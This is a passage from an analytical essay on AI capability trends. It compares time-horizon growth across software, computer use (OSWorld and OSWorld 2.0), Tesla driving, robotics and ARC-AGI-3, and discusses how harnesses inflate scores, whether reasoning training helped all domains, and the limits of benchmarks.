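|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 24 | 68 hours | 64 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 48 | about 4,400 hours | 68 hours | 5.3 minutes |

At the slower rate, the other task takes ten years to reach 64 minutes. We would expect a constant delay if whatever improves performance on software tasks also improves the other task in the same proportion. If the rates differ, most of the improvement in one domain does not carry over to the other.

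METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind software as of March 2025. But its evidence about domains with short horizons came almost entirely from OSWorld, and METR said it did not know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

### Computer use after 2025

OSWorld is a benchmark of short jobs on a desktop computer. People complete about 72% of them, and the median job takes about two minutes. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Anson Ho (2025) reported that the best system scored 42.5% in May 2025, and he expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark, still slightly below Ho's forecast.

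That paper also introduced a harder test, with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the model files an expense claim. It has to read a guide, find the right amounts on receipts, check them against bank records, and handle an email that changes the claim midway. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints a model passes, while full completion requires the whole task to be right.

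| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

In August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, fully completed 21.2% of tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 in full completion is less than one task. OpenAI has since called GPT-6 Astra "the world’s best computer use model", so the best score may now be higher.

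Partial scores make the models look much closer to finishing this kind of work than they are, because a half-finished expense claim is of little use. The share of tasks fully completed can also rise suddenly. If a model passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 95% of the time, it would complete 25% of tasks, and at 98% it would complete 58%. Real failures are not independent, since the best partial score is only about 55%, but progress could still look slow for a while and then very fast for the same reason.

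The main obstacle has changed as well. In a sample of 550 failures on the original OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* finds that on the new tasks, agents mostly operate the interface well but forget constraints, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. They spend less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes.

METR's formula gives a rough idea of whether computer use kept pace with software. With β = 0.6 and two-minute tasks, the rise from 42.5% to 83.5% takes the horizon from about 1.4 minutes to 13, which is slightly more than three doublings in 13 months, or one every four months. On the new benchmark, completing 20.6% of 1.6-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 20 minutes.

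For software, METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the software horizon was 16 hours, the gap between software and computer use was roughly 50- to 75-fold, within the range METR had found a year earlier. The estimate for computer use is probably too high, however, which weakens the apparent evidence for a constant delay. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and a 20-minute horizon would imply a much higher share.

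### Driving and robots

METR estimated Tesla's horizon from drivers' reports of how far the car went between disengagements (moments when the human takes over). It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant average rate, the horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, so an average of 100 minutes gives a horizon of about 69 minutes.

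The reports come from volunteers, who may use the system mainly where they expect it to work. Waymo is probably well ahead of Tesla, but METR says that Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to estimate its horizon. The figure of 20 months therefore describes only Tesla's product up to mid-2025. A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to when a car is safe without a driver, which requires far higher reliability. Ho calculated that, under METR's model, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of less than a minute at 99%.

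Tesla's slow rate is also weak evidence about general-purpose models. Tesla trains its system for driving, so an advance in language models helps it only if Tesla's engineers can reuse the method. The slow doubling suggests that the methods behind progress in software did not produce equally fast progress in driving, but it cannot show how well a general-purpose model would have learned to drive.

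There is even less evidence on robots. METR's data included RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and used the length of the demonstrations as the human time. However, METR's written results give no horizon or growth rate for robotics. It is therefore unclear whether AI performance on physical tasks is following performance on software tasks at a constant delay or falling further behind.

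### Unfamiliar puzzles and the software around the model

Scores rose fastest on a test designed to be unlike anything in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes small games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. For each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level on their first attempt.

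A model scores (h/a)² on a level, where h is the number of actions people typically need to finish it and a is the number the model needs. The score is capped slightly above the human score. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that never finishes scores zero. Later levels count for more.

In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

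These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model each new situation and controls what it can remember. In the standard harness, the model sees only the notes it chose to write down, not its earlier private reasoning. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools to keep that reasoning between moves and to summarise conversations that get too long.

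| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the harness accounts for the 37-point gap between the best scores. Astra did far better with OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Comparing its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% therefore credits the new model with a gain that partly came from the harness, a mistake TNW admits making in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With both models in the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%.

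The low score may also underrate the older model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games. Both the model and the harness therefore matter. Separating their effects would require running both models with both harnesses on the same games, since the public games differ in difficulty from the private ones that ARC Prize uses for its official scores. It is unclear which set is harder, because the foundation's paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy calls them harder.

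Only some improvements to harnesses carry over to new tasks. A harness from researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so *ARC-AGI-3* argues that scores from harnesses built for the test do not measure general progress. Keeping a model's reasoning is a more general technique that already helps with ordinary work. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts settings that a developer offers to all its customers and did not build for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

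NVIDIA took an agent it had built for optimising chip software, connected it to the games and used Claude Opus 5 as its model. The agent completed all 25 public games with a score of 100%. NVIDIA warns that this is not a controlled comparison with the model's official score of 30%, because the reasoning settings, the games and much else differed. Still, the agent's memory and its method of checking progress worked in two very different domains. Reusing such methods, which are outside the neural network, can raise scores on many tasks without any change to the model.

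It is also unclear how far Astra's 55-point gain on unfamiliar games carries over to other work. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the same as the model it replaced. It improved on long office tasks but did worse on bank customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks.

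Developers may also have trained for this kind of game. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose, because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. Its evidence is that a version of Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the code.

### Whether reasoning training sped up every domain

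OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in late 2024. If that kind of training mainly helps on tasks where a program can check the answer, progress should have sped up in mathematics and software but not in work that only people can judge.

*ARC-AGI-3* asserts that reasoning models succeed when the base model knows enough about a subject and the subject provides an exact measure of correctness. This fits the fact that reinforcement learning needs rewards. It also fits the history of the first ARC-AGI puzzles. Those puzzles have checkable answers, and models without reasoning still did poorly on them in March 2026. But the paper does not compare progress before and after late 2024 in subjects with and without checkable answers.

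METR's results do not settle the question either. Its software trend did speed up, from a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019 to 89 days since 2024. However, the 89-day figure depends on the choice of tasks, and the older set gives 109 days for the same period. METR also had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new set. More importantly, almost everything in METR's comparison of domains has a checkable answer, including computer use, where a program can inspect the final state of the machine. The main exception is driving, but Tesla's system is not a language model with reasoning training.

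A better test would use work such as legal advice or essays. Experts could grade answers from models released before and after late 2024 without knowing which model wrote them, and researchers could compare any change in the grades with the change in mathematics scores. Developers also added data and computation in the same years, so even a clear difference would not prove that reasoning training caused it.

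### Reasons for caution about the trends

Benchmarks may come mostly from areas where progress is likely. A good benchmark is cheap to run and easy to score, which also makes it easier to improve a model on it through reinforcement learning. METR acknowledges this, noting that its tasks include few of the main skills in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Its finding of exponential growth in every domain therefore applies to domains that someone could turn into a benchmark.

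Benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and its tasks have clear instructions and an automatic score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. Ho gives the example of an email, which a model can write in seconds, though a good reply may depend on a conversation in person last week or on what the sender wants from the relationship. If such obstacles make real work harder by a constant factor, they delay automation without changing the growth rate, but if they shrink more slowly than the other difficulties, the benchmark trends overstate how fast models are improving at real work.

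Even if the trends are right, the curves could be parallel without a common cause. If developers paid for data in each domain separately and raised every budget at about the same rate, horizons could double equally often in all of them. This applies the "contingent" reading of benchmark correlations to growth. On this reading, a domain that received investment two years later would be about two years behind. One domain can also advance far by itself, as when computers reached superhuman play in chess in 1997 but not in Go until 2016.

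The newest results in computer use fit this reading fairly well. Alibaba's general model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, completed 2.8% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in June 2026. Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* reported 18.5% for a Qwen model built for computer use and 21.2% for the larger version. Direct investment probably explains much of that rise. However, Qwen 3.7-Plus was tested with its reasoning turned off, and the newer models may also be better in general. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, reached a similar score, but Anthropic had also concentrated on computer use.
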